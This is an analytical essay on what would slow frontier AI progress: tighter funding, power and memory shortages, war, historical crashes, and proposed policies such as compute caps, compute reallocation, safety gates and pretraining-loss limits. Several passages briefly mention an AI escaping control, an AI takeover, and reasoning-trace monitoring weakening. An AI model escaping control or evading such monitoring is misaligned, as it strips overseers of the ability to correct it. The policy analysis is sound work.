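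The model's weakness is that it leaves out the labour of AI systems. It also excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own methods ever faster on a fixed number of chips. Leaving out AI labour was a reasonable simplification in 2025, when "labour" meant employees. Cotra estimates that AI may now make researchers' labour at Anthropic about ten times as productive. If labour grew tenfold in a year and everything else in the extended formula stayed the same, halving compute growth would slow progress by about 28%. Nobody knows whether the formula holds under such a rapid change, but 28% is much closer to the result of the simple calculation than to the 50% slowdown that would occur if progress depended only on compute.

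### Methods that only work at scale

A chip shortage can also make existing ideas less useful, because some methods help only in large training runs. Davidson considers this effect small and explains why with invented numbers. In the example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the old methods would have taken 10^26 operations, so the new methods appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. If the company instead tried the new methods at the 2025 scale, it might find them 2.5 times as efficient, which would mean that most of the gain didn't depend on the extra compute.

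Even so, on a log scale, a fall from 3.3 to 2.5 removes about a quarter of the yearly gain. Real companies may lose more or less than that, and Davidson wants them to publish the data that would show how much.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested publicly known methods at a very small scale. They combined the standard model design of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public training data of each year, trained models with up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Over the period, training became 12 times as efficient because of better data and 3.7 times as efficient because of better model designs. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient overall, or a little under twice as efficient each year.

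That is far less than sixfold. Part of the gap probably exists because the experiment leaves out companies' secret methods and everything that happens after pretraining. But we would also expect a gap if many methods need scale. The large share from data also matters for funding, because companies pay people to produce good data and use chips to generate and filter it. A company short of cash would have to cut back on data too.

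### Forecasts with slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues apply their model to OpenAI. They measure progress by METR's time horizon, the length of task that models can complete, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. They use OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth stays near its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows.

In this forecast, models that succeed half the time at tasks lasting a month arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If the models must succeed 80% of the time, the delay grows from four years to seven. Later milestones are delayed more because AI reaches the early ones while compute is still growing fast, then progresses more slowly toward the rest.

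To check how compute affects ability, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The developers used nearly the same methods within each family, so most of the difference in ability came from compute. The same slope fit both families well. The researchers estimate that doubling the training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 37%. The gains showed signs of leveling off at the top, and allowing for that raises the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

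These delays are long, but they are estimated from data from before AI did much AI research. They also assume that compute growth slows several years from now, so they are of little use for predicting 2027. Unless returns to scale really are levelling off, the model is useful mainly as an upper bound on the delay that several years of scarce money would cause.

### What happened in 2026

By most measures, AI progress sped up in 2026, even as the ten-year yield climbed above 5%. This suggests that expensive capital may not slow progress much. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026), gives the company's record of pretraining loss, measured on OpenAI's own code, which the models had not seen in training.

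*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. These figures are logarithms of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next piece of text. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it.

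The contrast is so large partly because the earlier line was nearly flat. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had about the same loss despite being released almost three years apart. In that period nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from later stages of training. GPT-4o and o3 also had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a broad capability index, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). So a sevenfold change in the loss trend does not mean that capabilities are improving seven times as fast. On 5 December METR itself noted that two such indices show no matching break, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use a longer output.

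The measurement may also be unreliable. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into pieces, and the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely.

*gw's Shortform* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer gw, raises the most interesting objection to the idea that scarcer money slows the models. OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years. Its co-founder Greg Brockman described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. OpenAI could then apply the methods it had accumulated to chips it had not been able to use well before. If gw is right, the company paid for much of the 2026 jump in earlier years, and the jump would have come at about the same time regardless of the bond market.

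### Small training runs and expensive research

In December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the strongest reason to doubt that scarcer money would slow the models. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations, fewer than outsiders had usually guessed.

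A run of that size does not need new data centres. Under assumptions that Epoch AI uses elsewhere in its analysis, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips could finish it in under six weeks. Colossus already had more than that in 2025. Even if every unfinished data centre lost its funding, the largest AI companies would still have enough chips for many such runs.

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the word "most" allows for the largest models, such as Mythos, to have used more. The statement also covers only one company, which believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals.

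IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish expects progress to keep speeding up as AI does more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs hardly grow. But the experiments behind an efficient model can use many times as much compute as its final training run, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His figures undermine the idea that a funding shortage would stop companies from training frontier models, but they don't show that Anthropic could have found its methods with fewer chips.

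### How far AI itself explains the speed-up

METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, bears more directly on research. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The figure was about 1.9 on Anthropic's internal capability index. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

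Anthropic gave METR data on training compute, internal models and forecasts for a future model, and let METR interview staff. METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain quite unsure how to combine it. Readers can't check the finding about bottlenecks because Anthropic removed that analysis.

If the finding is right, it counts against the pure-compute model. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra labour could not have roughly doubled progress if compute had tightly limited research. That rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, which he has seen economists endorse. He still thinks compute could become the limit somewhat later, when AI systems propose more experiments than the available chips can run.

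Others attribute less of the speedup to AI labour. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist notes on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. AI agents were too weak then to have caused that. Anthropic's models show a similar speedup a year later, perhaps because Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

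On that reading, the speed-up probably depended more on chips, because large-scale reinforcement learning uses a lot of them. Tadepalli's argument about research compute supports this, as does a result from Epoch AI. It found no acceleration on one of its four measures, a coding test that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. The more of the speed-up these explanations account for, the more a real shortage of compute could have slowed Anthropic.

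### Expensive money and scarce money

The largest companies had no such shortage. Capital cost more in 2026, but the hyperscalers spent more of it than ever. Fast progress can therefore coincide with high interest rates. But the events of 2026 can't tell us how models would have improved if lenders had cut off the hyperscalers or frontier developers as they cut off some of the neoclouds, or whether companies with cheaper capital would have run more experiments and moved faster still.

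Suppose a modest funding squeeze reduced the growth of compute from fourfold to threefold a year. If methods still improved sixfold a year, progress would slow by about 9%, delaying the models by roughly one month for every year the squeeze lasted. If improvements in methods depended entirely on compute, progress would eventually slow by 21%, a delay of two and a half months per year. In either case, little of the slowdown would appear in the first year.

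If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic's pace would still be more than 1.5 times what it was before. But if the speed-up was only 1.3-fold, the bottom of METR's range, the larger of the two effects would cancel nearly all of it.

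## Other events that hold AI back: power, chips, wars and crashes

A company with plenty of money may still be unable to get electricity or chips. In 2026, overloaded power grids and a shortage of memory chips probably held back the hyperscalers more than lenders did. Towns blocked data centres, and a war in the Middle East cut the supply of a gas chipmakers need. These shortages limited the growth of compute but did not reverse it. Some earlier setbacks were worse, including a crash that halved telecom investment and two periods when AI researchers lost much of their funding.

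### Waiting for power

In its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That is about twice what they used in 2025. A group of 93 large AI sites would draw around 50 gigawatts, Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Britain's peak demand is about the same. In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would need more power than the whole market now uses at its peak, according to Jiemian News (2026) in *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负*.

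Developers will probably never build much of the capacity in the queue, so its length overstates how far power holds AI back. In Texas, large users of electricity, mostly data centres, had asked to connect 63 gigawatts by December 2024. By January 2026 the requests had passed 230 gigawatts, although the state's record demand was 85 gigawatts, according to *Key questions on energy and AI* (IEA, 2026). In October the research firm Bernstein considered only about 35% of the planned US projects credible, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Parekh.

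Data centres do face long waits for power. A grid connection takes five to ten years in many places, a gas turbine about five, and a transformer two to three. Nscale, a British AI cloud company, planned a data centre in Essex where grid power may not arrive until the 2030s. In October, Microsoft reportedly withdrew as the main customer, and Nscale began to consider other sites and sources of power.

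Many US developers try to avoid the queue by generating their own electricity. They have planned 47 gigawatts of gas power at data centres, according to a talk on the IEA's findings (Kauf, 2026). About a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building. Because data centres need constant supply and their load swings sharply, developers have to install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than a site uses, and turbines are scarce. The IEA expects only 15 to 27 gigawatts of onsite gas to power data centres by 2030.

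Better rules could get projects connected to the grid sooner. Projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts, including wind and solar farms as well as data centres, are waiting for connections worldwide. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that better grid technology and more flexible connections could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of them to connect in the near term. A flexible connection lets the grid operator reduce a data centre's supply at busy times, so the operator can connect it before strengthening the network.

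The IEA's projections give a rough idea of how much all this slows the growth of compute. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, and the agency expects their use to triple by 2030, or grow about 25% a year, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. If chips did 40% more work per unit of electricity each year, compute in these data centres would grow about 1.75-fold a year, compared with 2.1-fold if electricity use kept growing at its 2025 rate. With methods still improving sixfold a year, effective compute would then grow about 7% more slowly on a log scale. The IEA's projection also takes funding and demand into account, so they cause part of this slowdown.

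The agency concludes that bottlenecks have made the fastest near-term growth less likely, but it has kept its central forecast close to its 2025 one. It also says growth could be faster after 2030, once new factories and power lines are ready.

### Memory and packaging

AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which delivers data fast enough to keep them busy. The leading systems contained less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and should contain more than 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte takes three times as much factory capacity to make as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Packaging, which encloses a finished chip and connects it to power and cooling, was already limiting output when memory also ran short in 2025. Memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'.

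A new memory factory takes about two years to open, so the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least late 2027. Until then, manufacturers can make enough memory for about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year. That roughly matches the growth the IEA expects anyway, so the shortage prevents faster growth but doesn't cause a slump.

AI companies get around the chip shortage mainly by outbidding makers of phones and laptops. This has benefited chip manufacturers, whose market value kept rising between October 2025 and February 2026. Over the same period, neoclouds lost almost all the market value they had gained since March 2025, while hyperscalers and chip designers stagnated.

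Makers of memory, turbines and transformers are adding some capacity to existing factories but building few new ones, according to the newsletter *The IEA Weighs in*. High prices would normally persuade them to expand quickly, but they probably fear owning empty factories if the boom ends. If so, the fear of a crash is prolonging the shortages.

### Wars and trade barriers

Chip factories use helium to cool their machines and keep them free of contamination, and have no substitute for it in making high-performance chips. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium until the 2026 war in the Middle East damaged its plants and partly closed the Strait of Hormuz, temporarily cutting off that supply. Taiwan and South Korea, which make most advanced chips, had bought more than half of their helium from the Gulf. Their manufacturers kept production going with stored helium and gas from other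 suppliers. Nvidia still doubled its quarterly revenue over the year to November, so any damage to chip supply was too small to stop the boom.

The war also made electricity more expensive in many regions, but demand kept rising. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts growth of 3.6% for the year. High gas prices should keep gas-fired generation roughly flat in 2026 before it rebounds in 2027, according to IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026).

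High electricity prices harm an AI data centre much less than a lack of electricity does. A data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt of capacity, including chips. At $45,000, with a 6% cost of capital and 60% of the budget spent on chips, each kilowatt has to earn investors about $8,000 a year. Using a kilowatt nonstop costs about $700 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, so doubling the electricity price would raise the total yearly cost by only about 8%. If the chips sit idle for a year waiting for power, the income they must later earn rises by 29%.

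A tariff that added 10% to the price of a chip would mean the chip had to earn 10% more each year, about five times the effect of the rise in yields during 2026. But governments that want data centres have reason to exempt chips. In April 2025, the Trump administration exempted servers and chips from its broad new tariffs. Export restrictions are harder to avoid, because a few producers, notably in China, supply some of the minerals needed for advanced power electronics.

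A war that closed Taiwan's chip factories would be a much bigger shock. Factories elsewhere could replace only a small part of the lost output at first, and new ones would take years. But existing chips would keep working. As a worst case, suppose that shipments of AI chips have doubled every year, that each chip lasts exactly five years, and that all deliveries then stop. After one year, companies would lose only about 3% of their chips, because the oldest batch was so small. They would lose a total of about 10% after two years, 23% after three and 48% after four.

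Such a war would at first act like a freeze on compute, slowing progress by perhaps 44%. After three or four years, compute would be shrinking fast, and even the richest company could do little about it.

### Towns that refuse data centres

Between January and mid-October 2026, at least 47 large US data-centre projects were delayed, withdrawn or blocked, according to RegLayer, a regulatory data firm that considers its count conservative. More than 1,000 communities tried to restrict AI infrastructure during the year, according to Parekh. In a University of Pennsylvania poll, over 60% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area. Data Center Watch counted 20 projects, worth $98 billion, blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025 alone. The two project counts may use different definitions, so we can't use them to judge whether blockages have become more common.

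Communities impose these restrictions deliberately, but the slowdown in AI is a side effect. Most of them want to keep their electricity bills down and protect their surroundings, and they have no particular reason to object if a company trains its next model elsewhere.

Companies can respond by paying for their own power or by moving. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and later invited applications for another 200 megawatts. Meanwhile, developers proposed more than 6 gigawatts across Southeast Asia, much of it in Malaysia. Singapore's restrictions probably sent some of that business there. Local bans will slow AI much more if they spread to most places with spare power, because companies that move will then have to wait in the new place too.

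### The rate rises of 2022–23

The Fed raised its target range from 0–0.25% in March 2022 to 5.25–5.50% in July 2023, a far larger increase than that of 2026. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, had predicted that rising rates would make speculative, long-term AI work harder to fund. Ng (2022), in *What Rising Interest Rates Mean for AI, Part 1*, bases this on the present value of a dollar that arrives in T years:

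PV = 1 / (1 + r)^T

Here r is the interest rate and PV is what the future dollar is worth today. A dollar in ten years is worth a dollar now if the interest rate is zero, but only 61 cents if it is 5%. Higher rates should therefore lead investors to prefer projects that pay off soon, such as software that saves a hospital money within two years.

Some of this happened. Argo AI, a self-driving company backed by Ford and Volkswagen, closed in October 2022, and global venture funding fell by 38% in 2023, according to the data firm Crunchbase. But investment in ever larger AI models grew, even though it was a highly speculative long-term bet. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, and Nvidia's data-centre revenue roughly tripled in the financial year that ended in January 2024.

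Ng also argued, in *What Rising Interest Rates Mean for AI, Part 2*, that a rise of a few percentage points in interest rates matters little to a project that returns 150%. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 raised the returns that investors expected. If they come to expect two dollars in ten years instead of one, the present value at 5% interest is $1.22, which is more than the $1 that the single dollar was worth at zero interest.

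His other reason for investing was that interest rates after inflation were still very low. That was no longer true by mid-2023, when inflation had fallen to about 3% and the Fed's rate was above 5%. AI investment grew anyway, which suggests that expected returns mattered more.

The episode is weaker evidence about technical progress. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before most of the rate rises. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta had combined capital expenditure of roughly $150 billion in both 2022 and 2023, as they moved money from other projects to AI. Their spending rose by more than half in 2024, even though the Fed's rate was above 5% until September. They could pay for that from their own profits, but they borrow much more now, so a similar rise in rates would hurt them more.

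### The telecom and dot-com crash

In the late 1990s, US companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for internet traffic that arrived much later than they expected. Investment in the internet and telecoms peaked at 1.1% of US GDP, according to Parekh, less than a third of the 3.6% projected for AI. The technology-heavy Nasdaq stock index peaked in March 2000 and had fallen 78% by October 2002. Between 2000 and 2003, US telecom companies cut their capital spending by more than half, and US venture capital investment fell from about $105 billion to about $20 billion.

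The network operators Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. The following year, a Singaporean company paid $250 million for about 60% of Global Crossing, whose network had cost billions. The fibre worked just as well after the sale. High-speed internet lines in the United States grew from about 7 million at the end of 2000 to 28 million at the end of 2003, and cheap spare capacity later helped video streaming to spread.

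The crash did slow the development of better network equipment. Lucent, the owner of Bell Labs, shrank from over 100,000 employees to about 35,000. Network operators had so much unused fibre that they waited several years to buy the next generation of faster optical links. Users hardly noticed, because the older equipment could carry far more traffic than they sent.

The chips left behind by an AI crash would be less useful than leftover fibre, because fibre lasts for decades while AI chips lose most of their value in about five years. The buildings, grid connections and knowledge of how to train good models would last longer than the chips.

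### When AI research lost its funding

AI researchers lost much of their funding in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, in periods now called AI winters, though nobody has a reliable figure for the total fall in spending. In 1966, a committee of US scientists concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and the US government stopped most of its funding for machine translation research. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill criticised AI in a report for Britain's Science Research Council, which then withdrew support from most AI research in the country. DARPA, the US military's research agency, spent about $15 million on a five-year programme in speech understanding and declined to fund a follow-up in 1976.

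AI funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Companies bought specialised computers to run them, until cheaper general-purpose machines destroyed that market in 1987. DARPA cut its AI spending by about a third between 1987 and 1989.

Many researchers left the field or renamed their work, and progress on expert systems slowed, but other methods kept improving. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, the method still used to train neural networks. IBM developed statistical methods for speech recognition throughout the 1970s and 1980s, funded by its computer business. The computers of the 1970s were too slow for much of what researchers were trying to do, so steadier funding might not have brought results much sooner.

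### Why some shocks slow a technology

Investors lost fortunes in the telecom crash, but the cables and millions of paying customers remained, so new owners had the means and a reason to continue. The AI researchers of the 1970s depended on a few government agencies and had almost nothing to sell, so when those agencies lost interest, there were no customers to replace their funding. IBM's speech researchers were safer because their employer had other income.

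Frontier AI companies now have large revenues and rich backers, so a crash would probably change who owns the data centres more than it would slow research. Research would still shrink if revenue fell along with share prices. How much continued would depend partly on how much the companies could fund without new investors. It would also depend on whether the buyer of a failed company kept its researchers working on frontier models or used its chips only to serve customers.

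Unlike a shortage of money, a shortage of power or chips would continue under new owners. Despite the shortages of 2026, there was enough of both for compute to keep growing. Losing Taiwan's chip factories for several years would leave too few chips for that growth to continue, and would slow every company that depends on those factories, however much money it had.

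## How a deliberate slowdown would work

A government that slows AI on purpose can choose what to restrict, and the proposals of 2025 and 2026 differ mainly in that choice. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) divides them into three types. Input limits reduce the resources, above all compute, that companies put into improving AI. Safety gates require a company to meet a safety standard before it goes further. Speed limits cap the amount of progress in a given time.

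Leicht thinks a lasting scheme would need all three in sequence. A government that has prepared none of them will probably respond to frightening progress with something cruder, such as shutting down a lab or banning new models. Leicht also distinguishes pacing from safety regulation. Someone could oppose detailed safety rules and still want slower progress to give legislators and the people who defend computer networks time to catch up.

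### A ceiling on training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the strictest input limit. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Companies would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and inspectors would monitor those runs. Smaller runs would need no permission. Companies could still sell their existing models and build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

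The ceiling of 10^24 operations is very low by the standards of 2026. Anthropic trained most of that year's Claude models with under 10^26 operations, a limit 100 times higher. Even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

To enforce the ceiling, governments would have to know where the chips are. New ones are fairly easy to track, since only a few factories make them. For those already sold, Scher and colleagues suggest combining sales records, compulsory reporting, data on electricity use and surprise inspections. They don't want to rely on owners coming forward, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

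Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. Anyone below the limit could therefore break the ban only very slowly, at least with the methods available when the treaty began.

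### Why the ceiling has to fall

Better methods let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number falls threefold each year. To keep the best permitted model equally capable, the ceiling would have to fall just as fast:

ceiling after t years = 10^24 / a^t

Here a is the yearly gain from better methods. The last column below uses the newer estimate of sixfold gains by Ho and colleagues.

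| Years after the start | Ceiling with threefold gains | Ceiling with sixfold gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |

If gains were sixfold a year, by the third year the ban would have to cover runs too small for the original treaty to monitor. The 16 unmonitored chips would also become more dangerous. They would at first need five years to match the original 10^24 run, but after two years they could do it in under seven months with threefold annual gains, or about seven weeks with sixfold gains. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

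For this reason, the treaty would also ban research on more capable general-purpose AI and on anything that makes violations harder to detect. Companies doing permitted medium-sized training runs could use only methods from an approved list. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that criminal penalties and the loss of investment would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

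If progress in methods fell in proportion, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 12% at the top of that range, and the ceiling would have to fall by only a tenth each year. But progress is uneven, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another discovery like that would suddenly leave the ceiling far too high.

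Training compute has also become a poorer guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that pretraining took up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now get much of a model's ability from later training, artificial data and distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Current rules often don't count the compute used for these methods. A regulator would have to decide which of them count towards the ceiling and revise the list as methods changed.

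Another weakness is that the ceiling applies only to training. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before anyone has built a model that can do much of AI research, because such a model could find better methods without a large training run. Once such a model existed, governments would have to control inference as well, which would require far more intrusive inspections. METR's finding that AI caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic suggests that the world was already close to having such a model by late 2026.

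### Limits on research compute

Without a research ban, a ceiling on individual training runs would leave most research unrestricted, since final runs use only about a tenth of R&D compute. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* therefore recommends a cap on a company's total R&D compute. Below the cap, the company would pay a tax that rises with the amount of compute it uses. A ceiling on individual runs would serve as a backstop against evasion.

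The essay says the choice between a cap and a tax depends on how harm grows. If harm could arrive suddenly, as with a model that escapes control, a cap is better because it fixes the amount of research. If harm grows gradually, as with job losses, a tax is better because it lets the most valuable research continue and drives out the rest. With a tax, the government can better predict the cost to industry, but it doesn't know how much research will remain. Companies will also be willing to pay more as the rewards of research grow, so the tax would have to rise over time.

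In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI developments and designs AI policy, published four options for US regulation in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The first is a temporary halt to all improvement of frontier models, including models that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. Compliance would be easy to audit, because almost any training would break the rule. Lifland and colleagues see this halt as a stopgap until something better is ready.

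Their next option is to require a company to use at least a set share of its compute for outside customers, perhaps 70%, and another for safety research, perhaps 25%, and to publish nearly all the code and results of that research. Auditors then wouldn't have to decide whether a project really concerns safety, because a company that used the 25% to improve its models would be giving the improvement to its competitors, and outsiders could spot a flagrant violation. The government would measure how capable the models were and adjust the minimums. It could use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.

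The minimums leave 5% for everything else, including all private research. In one worked example, a larger share of chips (7%) normally sits idle, so the minimums would have to apply only to chips in use.

### A company held to 20%

That example comes from Larsen and Dean, who also belong to the AI Futures Project and have worked out the idea of compute reallocation in the most detail. It shows a company before and after a 20% limit on capabilities research.

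| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that later feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The limit applies to the first two rows together, which fall from 66% to 20%. The company may still train frontier models, and may divide the 20% between experiments, data and final training runs. It can sell much more of its existing models' output. Its safety researchers get nearly three times as much compute as before, but Larsen and Dean count any project as capabilities research if it also makes models more capable, so much current safety work would probably have to fit within the 20%.

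Capabilities research loses 70% of its compute, but progress slows by less than that, partly because the company keeps its researchers, who will drop their least promising experiments first. The company can also keep its final training runs at full size. If these runs used a tenth of the 66% of compute that originally went to capabilities research, they took 6.6% of all compute and experiments took 59.4%. After the cut, experiments would get 13.4% of all compute, or 23% of what they had before.

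Under Greenblatt's formula, with research labour unchanged, methods then improve at (13.4 / 59.4)^0.45, or about 51%, of their old pace. We can combine this with the earlier assumptions that training compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve sixfold:

before: 1.39 + 1.79 = 3.18

after: 1.39 + 0.51 × 1.79 = 2.30

The two terms are the yearly growth in training compute and algorithmic efficiency, in natural logarithms. Progress slows by about 28%, much less than the 70% cut in compute.

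This estimate is probably too low for a company whose AI systems do much of the research, because those systems run on the same restricted chips. If research labour shrank as much as experiments did, methods would improve at 23% of their old pace, and total progress would slow by 44%. By the same arithmetic, a funding shortage that stopped training compute from growing would slow progress by the same amount. The company in the example would still have all its chips and many more customers.

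Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself ever faster, by about a year. They doubt that a year is enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

A limit on the share of compute also loosens as a company's total compute grows. If the total grows 2.2-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, then after about 18 months 20% of it equals 66% of the original total. The regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit the absolute amount. Leicht considers input limits in general fairly easy to game.

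### Safety gates

An input limit slows both safe and dangerous work. Lifland and colleagues' fourth option is to limit risk itself, which they think would be the best regime if governments could run it well. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government might require companies to keep existential risk, roughly the risk of human extinction or something as bad, below 1% a month. That figure is only an example, and a lenient one, since a company that stayed just below it all year would run a total risk of about 11%.

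The company would have to make a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that its system is safe enough. It could advance quickly if the case was strong. Otherwise, it might choose a safer method that needs ten times as much compute, which a cap on compute would discourage, because the lower risk would keep it under the risk limit.

Nobody can measure the risk of extinction. Competent assessors could disagree by a factor of ten, and an incompetent or malicious government could use the uncertainty to favour certain companies. Assessors would also need time to learn the job, so Lifland and colleagues would begin with cruder measures.

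IFP, a Washington think tank, prefers to leave companies alone until they cross a danger threshold. Regulators would first work out which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm, and how much of each is too much. A company that passed the threshold would have an incentive to move staff and compute into wider use of AI or into research that makes automation safer. This avoids slowing down too early, but it only works if regulators notice the crossing in time, and they might have only weeks to do so if AI research is speeding up.

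Scher and colleagues would stop AI development first and resume it once the world is ready. They suggest waiting for a years-long record of solving alignment problems and agreement among experts that the methods would work on a superintelligence, but leave the exact conditions open. Amodei's three-step plan is much milder and begins by placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. In November 2026, Amodei added principles for a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits while companies kept training models.

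### Limits based on pretraining loss

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not train past a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The industry would set the milestones for this in advance. Developers now watch for trouble largely by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki expects this method to work less and less well, and his example of a milestone is developing a successor to it. Once developers reached the milestone, they could continue to the next limit.

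Pretraining loss has some advantages for this purpose. Developers already measure it, and it has kept falling even as models ran out of room to improve on ordinary tests. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities mostly come from better prediction of text, so a limit on loss could hold back even abilities that nobody has thought to test for. He expects the next transformative abilities when OpenAI's measure, the logarithm of perplexity, falls to about 0.68 to 0.70.

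How soon such a limit would matter depends on how fast loss falls. Cotra, Denain and their colleague fitted a line to OpenAI's results since February 2026, and on that line loss falls by 0.05 in about four months. On the earlier line, the same drop would take more than two years. If the recent pace continues, companies would need to agree on a limit and a milestone quickly.

Loss is hard to compare across companies. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and OpenAI reports the average loss per token. If a model's total loss on a passage is 12, the average is 1.2 when the developer divides the passage into ten tokens and 0.8 when it uses fifteen, although the model predicts the passage equally well. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, so its models would appear closer to any limit. Dividing the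 loss by the number of characters would fix this, but each company also measures loss on its own code. The companies would need a shared set of test documents, kept secret so that nobody could train on it.

Kaplan supports sharing such measurements but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) sets these out with figures. One is that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a regulator who relied on loss would have judged GPT-4.5 the more advanced model.

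The other drawbacks concern how companies would respond. They can change the number by changing how they train a model or set up the test, and a limit would give them a reason to. They would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaced. Lorica notes Anthropic's related worry that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train.

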